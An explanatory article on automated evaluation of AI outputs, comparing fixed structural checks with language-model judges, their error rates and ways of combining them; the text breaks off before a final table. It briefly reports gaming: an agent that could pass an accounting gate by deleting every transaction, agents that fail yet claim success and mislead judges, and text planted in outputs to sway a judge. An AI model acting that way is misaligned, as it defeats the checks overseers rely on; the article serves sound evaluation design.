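# Structural checks as a first layer before grading by language models

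## What structural checks and model judges do, and how each can be wrong

Automated evaluation uses software to grade an AI system's outputs, so that developers can test thousands of answers without a person reading each one. Developers use it to compare versions of a model, check whether a prompt change has broken something, and block bad answers in live products before users see them. The grading software is broadly either ordinary code that applies a fixed test or a second language model that judges the output according to grading instructions. Evaluations of AI agents typically combine both with some human grading, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

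### How an evaluation runs

A run starts from a task, which consists of an input and a statement of what counts as success. The harness, the software that runs the evaluation, sends the input to the system under test and collects the output. For a simple question, the output is text. For an agent, which works through many steps with tools, the output is a trajectory, the record of its tool calls, the replies it got and its final answer. The harness then parses the output into a form a program can handle, such as a number or a set of named fields. One or more graders return a verdict on the result, and the harness records it.

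Suppose the task is to read an invoice and return its total and due date as JSON, a common text format for structured data. The model returns this, with the closing brace missing:

```
{"total": 500, "due": "2026-03-04"
```

A structural check is a fixed piece of code that tests the form of an output and gives the same verdict every time. Two lines of Python are enough here:

```
try: json.loads(output); verdict = "accept"
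except ValueError: verdict = "reject"
```

A judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare the outputs of an AI system. Its instructions can be just as short:

```
Compare the extracted data with the invoice. Are the total and the due date correct?
Answer ACCEPT or REJECT.
```

The code rejects this output, but the judge may well accept it, since both values match the invoice and the judge wasn't asked to check for a closing brace. If the model closes the brace but writes 5000 for the total, the output passes the code's check, but a competent judge rejects it.

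A structural check or a model judge can serve as a gate, meaning that an output it rejects goes no further. Many checks only contribute to a score. One example in OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a grading service the company is now retiring, averages an approximate match on a name with an exact match on an email address. An answer with the wrong email can still earn up to half marks, but it would fail if the email check were a gate.

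### What the code reads

| Kind of check | What the code reads | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing and schema | Whether the text parses; then field names, types and permitted values | A wrong value of the right type |
| Emptiness and truncation | Length without blanks; the recorded reason why the model stopped writing | A long answer with nothing useful in it |
| Repetition (a repetition detector) | How often the same words or spans recur | An argument that circles in fresh words |
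| Leaked tokens (a leak filter) | Characters and control tokens that should never reach the reader | Any stray token that nobody put on the list |

A schema is a formal description of the fields, types and permitted values that a structured output must have. Parsing an output is a weaker test than checking it against a schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* likewise distinguishes an older mode that ensures only valid JSON from a newer one that also ensures adherence to a schema. A model constrained to a schema as it writes will rarely fail a schema check, but the truncation check is still useful. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* explains that the guarantee holds only if the model does not refuse the request and the reply is not cut off early. The developer's code has to check a refusal field and a stop reason to detect these cases.

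### How code goes wrong

A structural check passes any output with the right form, and an empty output can have the right form. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a gate for an agent that repairs a set of accounts. The gate required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so the agent could have passed by deleting all the transactions. Reviewers reading line by line had found nothing wrong because each condition stated its requirement correctly. The fix was to add a test that the original transactions were still there.

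The same catalogue of agent tasks includes code checks for qualities that seem to require judgement. "The prose is readable" became an average of at most 25 words per sentence. "The runbook is complete" became seven required headings with some text under each. The check requires text because an earlier version passed a runbook that had all seven headings and nothing under them. These checks are proxies, so nonsense written in short sentences would pass the readability test.

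Code also rejects good work when its author anticipated too few of the ways an answer can be right. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, Anthropic found a grader that penalised the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Fixing this and other faults, and giving the model a less constrained setup, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 95%, though it is unclear how much of the rise came from the grader alone. Comparing an answer with a reference number tests content, so it is not strictly a structural check, but structural checks are also fixed rules in code and are brittle in the same way.

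Some rejections are hard to classify as right or wrong. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, gave a small Llama 3 model 30 extraction tasks and required that the whole reply parse as JSON. With a bare prompt, none passed, and replies often came wrapped in markdown code-block marks or with an explanation added. With a fuller system prompt, 28 passed. Rejecting a reply whose data are correct is right if a program feeds the reply straight into a parser, because the program would crash, but wrong if a person reads it. What counts as a sound output depends on who or what receives it, so the developer has to settle that before counting any errors.

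### How judges go wrong

A judge's verdict can change from one run to the next and with features of the input unrelated to quality. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had eight models pick the better of two answers, then had them choose again with the order swapped. The smallest model changed 32% of its choices, and MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model, changed 14.7%. Judges can also show leniency, a steady tendency to accept faulty outputs or score them too high. Researchers have measured this in judges of feedback on student programs.

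A more mundane weakness is that the harness must parse the judge's reply, and someone has to decide what happens when it can't. In OpenAI's service, an answer scores 0 if the judge's reply is not a number or the grading code crashes, so a broken grader counts against the answer. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which pairs of judges debated, an unreadable first verdict became a vote for answer A. The software did not log how often this happened, and Yang and colleagues decline to credit the debates with the gains in accuracy that followed. A permissive default is worse for a gate. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, mentions a hackathon entry that recorded a non-JSON reply as "clean".

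### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty, and an invented rule R with these verdicts:

| | R rejects | R accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound outputs | 18 | 882 | 900 |

A false accept is a faulty output that a check or judge passes. R passes 40 of the 100 faulty outputs, a false-accept rate of 40%. A false reject is a sound output that a check or judge fails. R fails 18 of the 900 sound outputs, a false-reject rate of 2%. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that a check or judge flags, which is always 100% minus the false-accept rate, here 60%. Bhardwaj and colleagues insist on reporting both error rates because a gate would have no false accepts if it rejected everything and no false rejects if it accepted everything.

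Neither rate gives the probability that a single rejection is correct, because that also depends on how common faults are. Of the 78 outputs R rejected, 18 were sound, a little under a quarter. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs had been faulty, R, with the same error rates, would have rejected 6 faulty outputs and about 20 sound ones. Roughly three in four rejections would then have been mistakes, despite the low false-reject rate.

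### Two ways to combine a rule and a judge

We now add a judge J with a false-accept rate of 30% and a false-reject rate of 5%. If either R or J can reject an output on its own, the output passes only when both accept it; if either can accept an output on its own, one acceptance is enough.

Let a_R and a_J be the false-accept rates of R and J, and b_R and b_J their false-reject rates. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that J is equally likely to miss a faulty output whether or not R misses it, and equally likely to reject a sound output whether or not R rejects it. If either can reject an output on its own, a faulty output gets through only when both miss it, so the combined false-accept rate is a_R a_J. A sound output is rejected when at least one of them rejects it, so the combined false-reject rate is b_R + b_J − b_R b_J. If either can accept an output on its own, the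 false-accept rate is a_R + a_J − a_R a_J and the false-reject rate is b_R b_J.

| | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| R alone | a_R = 40% | b_R = 2% |
| J alone | a_J = 30% | b_J = 5% |
| Either may reject | a_R × a_J = 12% | b_R + b_J − b_R × b_J = 6.9% |
| Either may accept | a_R + a_J − a_R × a_J = 58% | b_R × b_J = 0.1% |

If an output is rejected whenever either the structural check or the model judge rejects it, 12 faulty outputs out of the 1,000 pass and 62 sound ones are stopped. If it is accepted whenever either accepts it, 58 faulty outputs pass and one sound output is stopped. The formulas are standard in medicine, where the fault is a disease. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2024) derives them for pairs of diagnostic tests.

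The direction of these changes does not depend on R and J being independent. Any faulty output that passes both R and J has passed R, so a judge that can only reject cannot raise the false-accept rate above R's own, however bad the judge is. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this and conclude that planting text in an output to persuade the judge gains an attacker nothing, because the output must still pass R. Persuading the judge would be enough if either R or J could accept an output alone.

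The size of the gain depends on how many faulty outputs both checks miss. In the example, R misses 40 and J misses 30. If R also misses all 30 that J misses, then those 30 still get through when either check may reject, and R catches nothing that J misses. If the two never miss the same output, none get through. The number of sound outputs rejected varies much less, between 45 and 63, so the harm from adding a second check that can reject is fairly predictable.

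An invoice-payment agent that Handschuh and colleagues report on is near the favourable end. Of 300 synthetic invoices that it should not have paid, the agent paid 178 when only a small language model checked them and 89 when only code did. When either could reject an invoice, it paid none. If their errors had been independent, it would have paid about 53. The number of legitimate invoices held rose from 2 of 200 with the model alone to 7 with both. The zero probably overstates how well the design works, because 29 of 600 bad invoices got through in a blind test run before the developers had added some of the checks. That is still well below the 98 or so expected if the errors were independent.

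Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, tested two ways of combining model-based detectors of unwanted traits, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), on the same 720 replies. A judge alone flagged 71.6% of the replies that showed the trait and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the rest. Rejecting replies flagged by either detector raised the detection rate to 88.0% and the false-reject rate to 25.3%. Requiring both flags lowered detection to 50.7% and eliminated false rejects. The reference labels came from another automatic judge, so these figures measure agreement with that judge, not with human readers. The two detectors' errors overlapped slightly more than expected by chance, whereas *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found a combined detection rate close to the rate expected if errors were independent.

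### Why the order matters

The order of R and J doesn't change the final verdicts, but it does change the cost. Commey estimates that a thousand outputs cost roughly one cent to check with an exact-match test in code and $10 to $50 to grade with a judge. The code should therefore run first, so that the judge grades only the outputs the code hasn't already decided.

How much this saves depends on how R and the judge are combined. If either can reject an output, the judge must still grade everything R accepted. In the example that is 922 of 1,000 outputs, a saving of less than 8%. The saving grows when faults are more common: if 600 of the 1,000 outputs were faulty, R would stop 368 before they reached the judge. If either can accept an output, the judge grades only the 78 that R rejected.

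Anthropic advises developers to use code where possible and a model where necessary, but this doesn't settle whether a rejection by the code should be final. If it is final, the example loses 18 sound outputs, but no judge has to grade the 78 rejected outputs. If a judge reviews them, it would rescue 17 of the 18 sound outputs but also readmit 18 of the 60 faulty ones. Whether a review is worth the faults it readmits depends on error rates that developers can only learn by measuring them on real systems, separately for each fault.

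## Chrome's theme generator: an evaluation that runs rules first

Chrome for Developers, Google's documentation site for web developers, offers a course on testing applications built on language models. Its running example is ThemeBuilder, an app that generates a brand identity. The user enters a company's name, description, audience and tone, and the model returns a motto and colour palette as JSON. According to Chrome for Developers' *Your mental model for AI testing*, the motto must be short and inoffensive, the text must be readable against its background, and the motto and colours must suit the brand.

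ThemeBuilder is a teaching example and comes without error rates. But Google has published the rules and the judge's prompts, so readers can work out how the rules would apply to a given output and what the judge would still have to assess.

### The rules

In *Design your evaluations*, Chrome for Developers assigns objective criteria to ordinary code and subjective ones to a judge. Most of the code is in *Build rule-based evaluations*, which uses Zod, a TypeScript library for declaring schemas.

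| Rule | What the code requires | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | The text parses | A missing closing brace |
| All keys present | A motto and a palette with four named colours | `tagline` instead of `motto` |
| No empty values | At least one character in the motto; a colour code in each colour field | `""` |
| Motto length | At least one word and no more than a set maximum | A ten-word motto |
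| Hexadecimal colours | `#` and then exactly three or six hexadecimal digits | `grey`, `##00C2FF` |
| Contrast | A text-to-background ratio of at least 4.5 | Light grey on white |

Some of these rejections depend on how the app uses the output. For instance, browsers can display a colour named `grey`, but the contrast function needs digits to calculate with.

The course gives the motto limit as "under six words" in some places and as six words or fewer in others, so a six-word motto could pass or fail depending on which version a developer implements. Before counting words, the code deletes everything except unaccented Latin letters, digits and spaces. It therefore counts zero words in a motto of three dots and correctly rejects it, but it also wrongly rejects a motto in Russian or Japanese for the same reason. A team testing only in English would never see this error.

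The contrast rule uses a formula that the web's main standards body sets out in W3C's *Technique G18*. It starts from the luminance of each colour, a measure of how bright the colour looks:

L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

Each of R, G and B is calculated from c, the corresponding colour value divided by 255. It equals c/12.92 if c is at most 0.04045, and ((c + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4 otherwise. The contrast ratio is (L₁ + 0.05)/(L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ is the luminance of the darker one.

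A palette with dark grey text, `#333333`, on a black background fails the contrast rule. Hexadecimal 33 is 51, and 51/255 = 0.2. The conversion gives ((0.2 + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4 ≈ 0.0331. The three channel values are equal and the weights sum to 1, so the grey's luminance is also 0.0331. Black has a luminance of 0, so the contrast ratio is 0.0831/0.05 ≈ 1.66, far below the minimum of 4.5.

Near the threshold, colours that look almost identical can get different results. On a white background, the grey `#777777` has a ratio of 4.48 and fails, while `#767676` has 4.54 and passes. Chrome's written description gives the requirement as a ratio above 4.5, but its code also accepts exactly 4.5, as W3C does. W3C applies this threshold to text smaller than 18 points, or 14 if bold. The function doesn't account for text size, so it could reject a palette that would be acceptable for a motto in large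 type. It also compares only the text and background colours, so a palette would pass even if its other two colours made a button illegible.

Rules are code and can contain bugs, so Chrome for Developers recommends testing them on outputs whose verdicts are known. Its own printed example has a bug. The contrast function puts its verdict in a field called `status`, but the test reads `label`. As printed, the test would find no verdict and fail, even though the function correctly rejected the colours.

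### Three outputs

Suppose the user runs Moon Cafe, a cosy late-night coffee shop for students and night owls that Chrome for Developers uses as an example. Here are three invented outputs, in which `P` stands for the same complete palette:

```
{"motto": "Good coffee after midnight.", "colorPalette": P
{"motto": "", "colorPalette": P}
{"motto": "Sleep is for losers.", "colorPalette": P}
```

The palette has cream text, `#F5E6D3`, on a dark violet background, `#1E1B2E`, with a contrast ratio of about 13.7.

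The output with the missing brace fails to parse, so no other rule can run. Its motto and colours are fine, but the app can't read them. The output with the empty motto parses and has legible colours, but it fails the schema check. The error identifies the faulty field, so the developer knows what to fix.

A theme with the motto "Sleep is for losers." passes every rule because the motto has four words, the colours are valid and the text is readable. The judge decides whether the motto is cheeky or insulting and whether it suits a cosy café. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends a separate prompt for each of three criteria: the motto's fit with the brand, the motto's toxicity and the palette's fit with the brand. Each prompt asks for a rationale followed by PASS or FAIL, and a schema also constrains the judge's reply. The prompt for the motto's brand fit tells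 the judge to ignore offensiveness, so "Lift big or be a loser." passes that check for an aggressive gym, and the toxicity judge has to catch the insult.

People may disagree about such cases, so a developer has to check the judge against human verdicts. In *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, Chrome for Developers suggests having people label 30 to 50 outputs and revising the prompt until the judge agrees with them on, say, 85% of the outputs. In one labelled example, a palette for a cosmetic dentist has near-black text on white, with a contrast ratio of about 16. The human label is FAIL because the main colour is bright yellow, which suggests stained teeth, a problem that no format or contrast rule would catch.

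Rules can sometimes catch failures that are classed as matters of taste. Chrome for Developers lists a clashing neon palette for Moon Cafe as a brand mismatch, which makes it a matter for the judge. But the palette's green text on magenta has a contrast ratio of only 2.3, so it would fail the contrast rule anyway.

### When the rules come first

The diagram that accompanies the course's code, *Evals 101 for web developers*, shows Chrome's test suite sending every output to the rules and the judges side by side. If a failed rule stopped an output, only "Sleep is for losers." would reach the judges, and the three outputs would need three judge calls instead of nine.

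The rules come first mainly in the sense that developers write them first and can run them cheaply at any time. Chrome for Developers' *Run evaluations* recommends running them on 10 to 30 fixed inputs at every code merge, aiming for a 100% pass rate and stopping to fix any failure. The judges run alongside them on about 30 inputs. Running both together helps somewhat during development, because a developer can see a low-contrast palette and an off-brand motto in the same run. It makes less sense when an output doesn't parse, because there is no motto to put in the judge's prompt.

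Chrome for Developers also suggests running the rules in the live app, which would reject any answer that breaks one and generate another. In the tests, the criterion that overrides the others is toxicity, which a judge assesses. An output with a toxic motto scores 0 overall, while other outputs get 0.6 for a fitting motto and 0.4 for fitting colours.

### Other guidance on ordering graders

Other organisations divide grading between code and judges in much the same way. Anthropic's developer documentation ranks code first among grading methods, as the fastest and most reliable. OpenAI recommends a judge "when code falls short", as with open-ended answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework. In *Standard Scorers*, AISI recommends using a model grader to check a fact when the output is too complex for text matching.

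They agree less on how to combine the verdicts, and mostly leave this to the developer. Anthropic describes weighted scores, a requirement that every grader pass, and hybrids of the two. OpenAI's service takes a formula, so a developer can make a parse check a gate by multiplying the quality score by the check's result, which is zero if the output fails to parse. Inspect can run graders independently or, as AISI's *Multiple Scorers* explains, merge their results by majority vote. A vote suits structural checks poorly, since output that fails to parse could still pass if two lenient judges approved it.

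They also differ on whether grades should be pass/fail. Chrome for Developers prefers binary labels for judges because models tend to bunch numerical scores in the middle or inflate them. OpenAI prefers scores that rise gradually with quality. Its advice is partly for developers who use grades to train a model, which requires rewarding small improvements. A binary verdict seems the natural choice for deciding whether a program can read an output.

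Anthropic and AISI also give examples of brittle grading. Anthropic lists brittleness to valid variations as a weakness of code graders, and advises against requiring an agent to call its tools in a fixed order, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author didn't foresee. It also describes tasks in a benchmark by METR, an independent evaluator, where the instructions were to reach a stated score but the grading required exceeding it. Models that followed the instructions were marked down. Chrome's two versions of the contrast threshold could cause the same error. In Inspect, the answer "60%" does not match a numerical target of 60, because it could also mean 0.6. AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* advises listing both forms as targets if developers want to accept both.

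Under AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect counts an answer in the wrong format as incorrect, because following the format is part of the task. If the judge's verdict is unreadable, Inspect leaves the answer unscored and excludes it from the average. In AISI's example, with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one crash during scoring and one unreadable verdict, Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2. OpenAI's service scores both kinds of grading failure as 0, so it would average 1/4 on the same four. Inspect's figure is the better estimate of the model's ability if grading fails at random. If grading fails mostly on strange outputs, leaving them out makes the model look better than it is, so the number of unscored answers matters as well.

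### When a schema constrains the model

A developer can also prevent malformed output with constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates. Constrained decoding removes the candidates that would break the schema, so a finished output always conforms to it.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding on five small open models with 14 tasks each. Four of the models each broke the schema on one to three tasks without constraints, and none did with them. The constraints also corrected some content, such as prices that two models had returned as text instead of numbers.

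A model could produce valid output without understanding the task. One task called for a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search call, which was valid because the schema required at least one call. Another model made both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue".

Larger tests also show that output can be valid in form without being correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment on tool calls. Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time without a schema, and adding one did not improve correctness. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5.

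*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4 met the schema on 99.3% of records, weighted by difficulty, but only 79.8% of the values matched the reference. The second figure is probably a low estimate of what such models can do, because the test was strict ("United States" scored zero where the reference had "American") and the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Every value in the 0.7% of records that broke the schema also counted as wrong. A schema check would catch those records but miss the wrong values in the others.

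For ThemeBuilder, constrained decoding would make the missing brace very rare, but the other rules would still be needed. A schema that only requires the motto to be text allows an empty one, and even a minimum length would allow "TBD". OpenAI's software accepts a Zod schema directly, but converting it to a JSON schema would drop the word limit, which is a custom function, unless the developer rewrote it as a text pattern. The contrast rule does arithmetic on two fields, which a JSON schema cannot do. Services also differ in which parts of a schema they support. Databricks, a cloud company that hosts language models, doesn't support text patterns in its schemas for function calls, so a model there could still return `grey` as a colour.

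Constrained decoding can make the remaining failures worse. In 2024, the developer Simon Willison quoted Ted Sanders of OpenAI as saying that a confused model can get stuck writing technically valid output until it reaches the token limit, and that developers pay for all of it. A check on length or on the recorded stop reason would catch this.

Stray text inside a valid field is harder to catch. By early September 2026, a user of OpenAI's developer forum had reported schema-constrained answers with foreign scripts or leaked reasoning just before a closing quotation mark. This is one user's report, but if foreign scripts did appear, ThemeBuilder's rules would miss them because the word counter deletes characters from other alphabets before counting. A four-word English motto followed by a few Chinese characters would still count as four words and pass.

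## Judges of feedback on student programs: how leniency was measured

ThemeBuilder's judges handle whatever its rules can't test, but Google gives no figures on how many faults they miss. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how many faults 14 models missed when judging whether comments on students' faulty programs were correct, a task where simple rules are little help.

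### The programs and the human labels

The test used 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. For each program, a model received the assignment, the student's code and the test cases. It had to correct the code with as few changes as possible and write comments for the student, each with a line number. If a program received several comments, each counted as a separate output.

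Human experts labelled every comment from six of the models. They counted a comment as valid if it identified a real mistake, suggested an improvement or gave a harmless explanation of the code. Invalid comments were wrong or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Labelling the comments from five of the six models took about 200 hours. Of the 5,973 comments, 5,520 (92.4%) were valid. The share ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude 3 Opus.

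All 14 models then acted as judges. Each was given the assignment, the student's program, the corrected version, the test results and the comments. The prompt included a worked example and instructions to list the student's mistakes and the corrections, then analyse each comment before labelling it "valid" or "invalid". A careless prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

### What the judges missed

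Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias". Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of leniency because invalid comments are rare. Labeling every comment valid would be right 92.4% of the time, while a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones would be right only 90.6% of the time. Per 1,000 comments, that judge would reject 19 invalid ones and 37 valid ones, so most of a judge's rejections can be wrong even when it is lenient.

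The judges also tended to miss the same invalid comments. All 14 missed more than a quarter of them (the paper gives both 26% and 29%), so no method of counting votes could catch those. Only 2% of the invalid comments were recognised by all 14.

In 9.7% of cases, the verdict was lost because the harness couldn't match it to a comment. The judge had reworded the comment, used the wrong field name or invented a label such as "partially valid". Approximate text matching and a fixed list of labels cut these losses to 3.5%.

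### From the true pass rate to the reported one

Let w be the true share of outputs that are valid, q₁ the share of valid outputs that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of invalid outputs that it rejects. The detection rate used earlier is q₀, and the false-reject rate is 1 − q₁.

The judge accepts two groups of outputs. Valid outputs that it accepts make up q₁w of the total. Invalid outputs make up 1 − w of the total, and the judge accepts a share 1 − q₀ of them. The pass rate it reports is the sum:

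p = q₁w + (1 − q₀)(1 − w)

With w = 0.9, q₁ = 0.96 and q₀ = 0.25, this gives a judged pass rate of 0.864 + 0.075 = 0.939, or 93.9%, for a system whose true pass rate is 90%.

Besides introducing an error of 3.9 points, the judge shrinks the differences between systems. If w were 0.8, the judge would report 91.8%, so an improvement from 80% to 90% would look like a gain of 2.1 points, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise. In general, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.21 here.

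In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Lee, Zeng and colleagues also show that the reported rate is too high whenever the true rate w is below (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), which is about 0.95 for this judge. Above that point, the sound outputs that the judge rejects outnumber the faulty ones it accepts. It would report 95.8% for a system that is right 99% of the time, so a lenient judge can still underrate a very good system.

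### Why a majority vote helped little

Jain and colleagues compared methods of estimating each model's true share of valid comments, and scored each method by its largest error across the six labelled models. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 points. It was evidently too strict, since estimates for Qwen Coder Plus ranged from 75.2% to 97.6% and the true figure was 92.8%, which is 17.6 points above the lowest estimate.

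A majority vote, which passed a comment if at least 8 of the 14 judges accepted it, was off by 14.8 points. Missing verdicts caused most of this error. If the harness couldn't read a judge's reply, it didn't count towards the eight acceptances, so valid comments could fail. After the researchers repaired the data, the error fell to 4.8 points.

The repaired vote still caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. If 14 judges made independent errors and each rejected 25% of invalid comments, an invalid comment would fail only about 4% of the time, because at least seven judges would have to reject it. Voting amplifies the judges' tendencies, so whether it helps or hurts depends on whether most of them are right about an output. The real vote caught more than 4% because some faults were plain enough for many judges to notice.

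Other panels contain less independent information than their size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated that ten judges with correlated errors were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2, and that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

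### The minority veto

Jain and colleagues reduced the largest error to 2.8 points by using a minority veto, under which a comment failed if at least 4 of the 14 judges rejected it. Missing verdicts did little harm because only explicit rejections counted.

The veto raised the detection rate to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid comments. Independent judges with q₀ = 0.25 and q₁ = 0.96 would have caught about 48% of invalid comments and rejected only 0.2% of valid ones. Per 1,000 comments, the veto would pass about 52 invalid ones and reject about 42 valid ones. These errors nearly cancel in the total, but 69% of the invalid comments would still reach students, so the veto is much better for estimating a pass rate than for blocking individual comments.

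The threshold of four also came from the human labels, and another panel might need a different one. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes a seven-judge panel in which strict judges outnumbered lenient ones. Its close votes erred towards rejecting sound answers, and a veto would make that worse.

### Correcting the score

If q₁ and q₀ are known, a developer can solve the pass-rate formula for w:

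w = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the judge above, this is (0.939 + 0.25 − 1)/0.21 = 0.9, the true value. Lee and colleagues take this correction from a 1978 method for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The correction remains unbiased even if the true pass rate changes after calibration, as long as q₁ and q₀ stay the same.

However, dividing by 0.21 magnifies any error in the estimates almost fivefold. If the developer put q₁ at 0.97 instead of 0.96, the corrected pass rate would be 85.9% instead of 90%. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, 200 human labels split evenly between valid and invalid outputs would leave a margin of error of roughly ±17 points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Labelling 200 random outputs by hand and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about ±4 points.

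A better judge can make the correction worthwhile. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and found none accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human labels directly. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

Jain and colleagues used the same formula in a regression across all the models at once. Each of the 14 judges graded each of the 14 models' comments, giving 196 acceptance rates. From these the regression estimated 42 unknowns: each model's true share of valid comments and each judge's q₁ and q₀. Without human labels it did badly, with an error of 15.8 points, because acceptance rates alone can't distinguish good comments graded by strict judges from worse comments graded by more lenient ones.

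Human labels for one model were enough for the regression to match the best veto. With five labelled models, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. An average is an easier test than the one applied to the veto, whose 2.8 points was its worst error over six models. But with four or more labelled models, even the worst choice of calibration data beat the best vote. The regression needed thousands of human labels and corrects only the overall rate. It can't identify the invalid comments, so it can't serve as a gate.

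### Adding a structural gate

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and that 40 of those have structural faults, such as broken JSON or an empty field. A perfect structural gate rejects only those 40. The judge again has q₁ = 0.96 and q₀ = 0.25, with the same q₀ for structural and other faults.

| | Judge alone | Gate, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Structural faults caught, of 40 | 10 | 40 |
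| Other faults caught, of 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Faulty outputs passed | 75 | 45 |
| Sound outputs rejected, of 900 | 36 | 36 |
| Reported pass rate (true rate 90%) | 93.9% | 90.9% |

The gate raises the number of faults caught from 25 to 55 and brings the reported pass rate within one percentage point of the true rate. The judge is no better than before at finding the other faults.

The least certain assumption is that the judge misses both kinds of fault at the same rate. The gate helps only by catching structural faults that the judge would have missed. It would catch 15 more faults if all 25 that the judge catches were structural, and 40 more if none were. A real gate might also reject some sound outputs.

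Jain and colleagues' data are not enough to determine how well judges detect structural faults. The researchers reran any model that failed to produce its feedback, so the comments that people labelled had already passed a basic check of form. The detection rate below 25% therefore applies to faults of content.

About a fifth of the invalid comments, 91 of 453, referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. A script might have caught some of these by looking up each variable name or quoted line that a comment mentions and flagging any that don't appear in the program. It would need exceptions for comments that recommend new code, and nobody in this study tried it.

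### Lenient, accurate and strict judges

Earlier work had already found that judges can be lenient. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) modelled a judge as giving the right verdict some of the time and otherwise accepting the answer with a fixed probability. It estimated that probability at 0.69 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B, but 0.19 for JudgeLM-7B. These models are now old, so recent evidence is more useful.

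Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models each write a judgment under the conditions of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The official committee gave them 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave them 88, 90 and 85. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave each judgment 0 out of 30, while GPT-4o gave each 28.

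Some of the faults were structural. The weakest script lacked a complete header and the panel's signatures. The committee gave it 1 point out of 20 for construction, while GPT-4o gave it 15. A program could have checked for both missing elements. However, three scripts and one judge that was already dated at the time are weak evidence about judges in general.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found much less leniency. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked science answers against lists of ten points that each answer should contain. It credited 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those present, which raised the average score by about half a point. Such inflated scores let too many answers pass, but the pass or fail decisions were still right at least 90% of the time at pass marks from four to seven points. These figures exclude 30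 of the 210 answers because the judge's output for them couldn't be parsed.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It tested 27 judges on 1,019 human-labelled records of AI agents operating computers, of which 57% were failures. False accepts outnumbered false rejects three to one overall and about two to one among the strongest judges. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work, so an agent that failed but claimed success could easily mislead them. Removing that account changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5–7%.

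Judges can also be accurate when they have a reference answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models 600 answers to hard questions along with the correct answers, and the models' verdicts were right 96.5% of the time on average. False accepts made up 81.3% of the errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. The true accuracy is probably somewhat lower, because when at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, their verdict became the official label, so an error that nearly all of them shared would count as correct.

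Other judges are too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models to judge, without running tests, whether short Python programs met their requirements. With the plainest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26% of the correct programs in one set and 58% in another. Across all the models, nearly half of the wrong rejections were for logic errors that didn't exist. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, partly because it failed correct answers that lacked detail.

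Here are the corresponding rates, with the pass rate that each judge would report for a system whose outputs are 90% sound:

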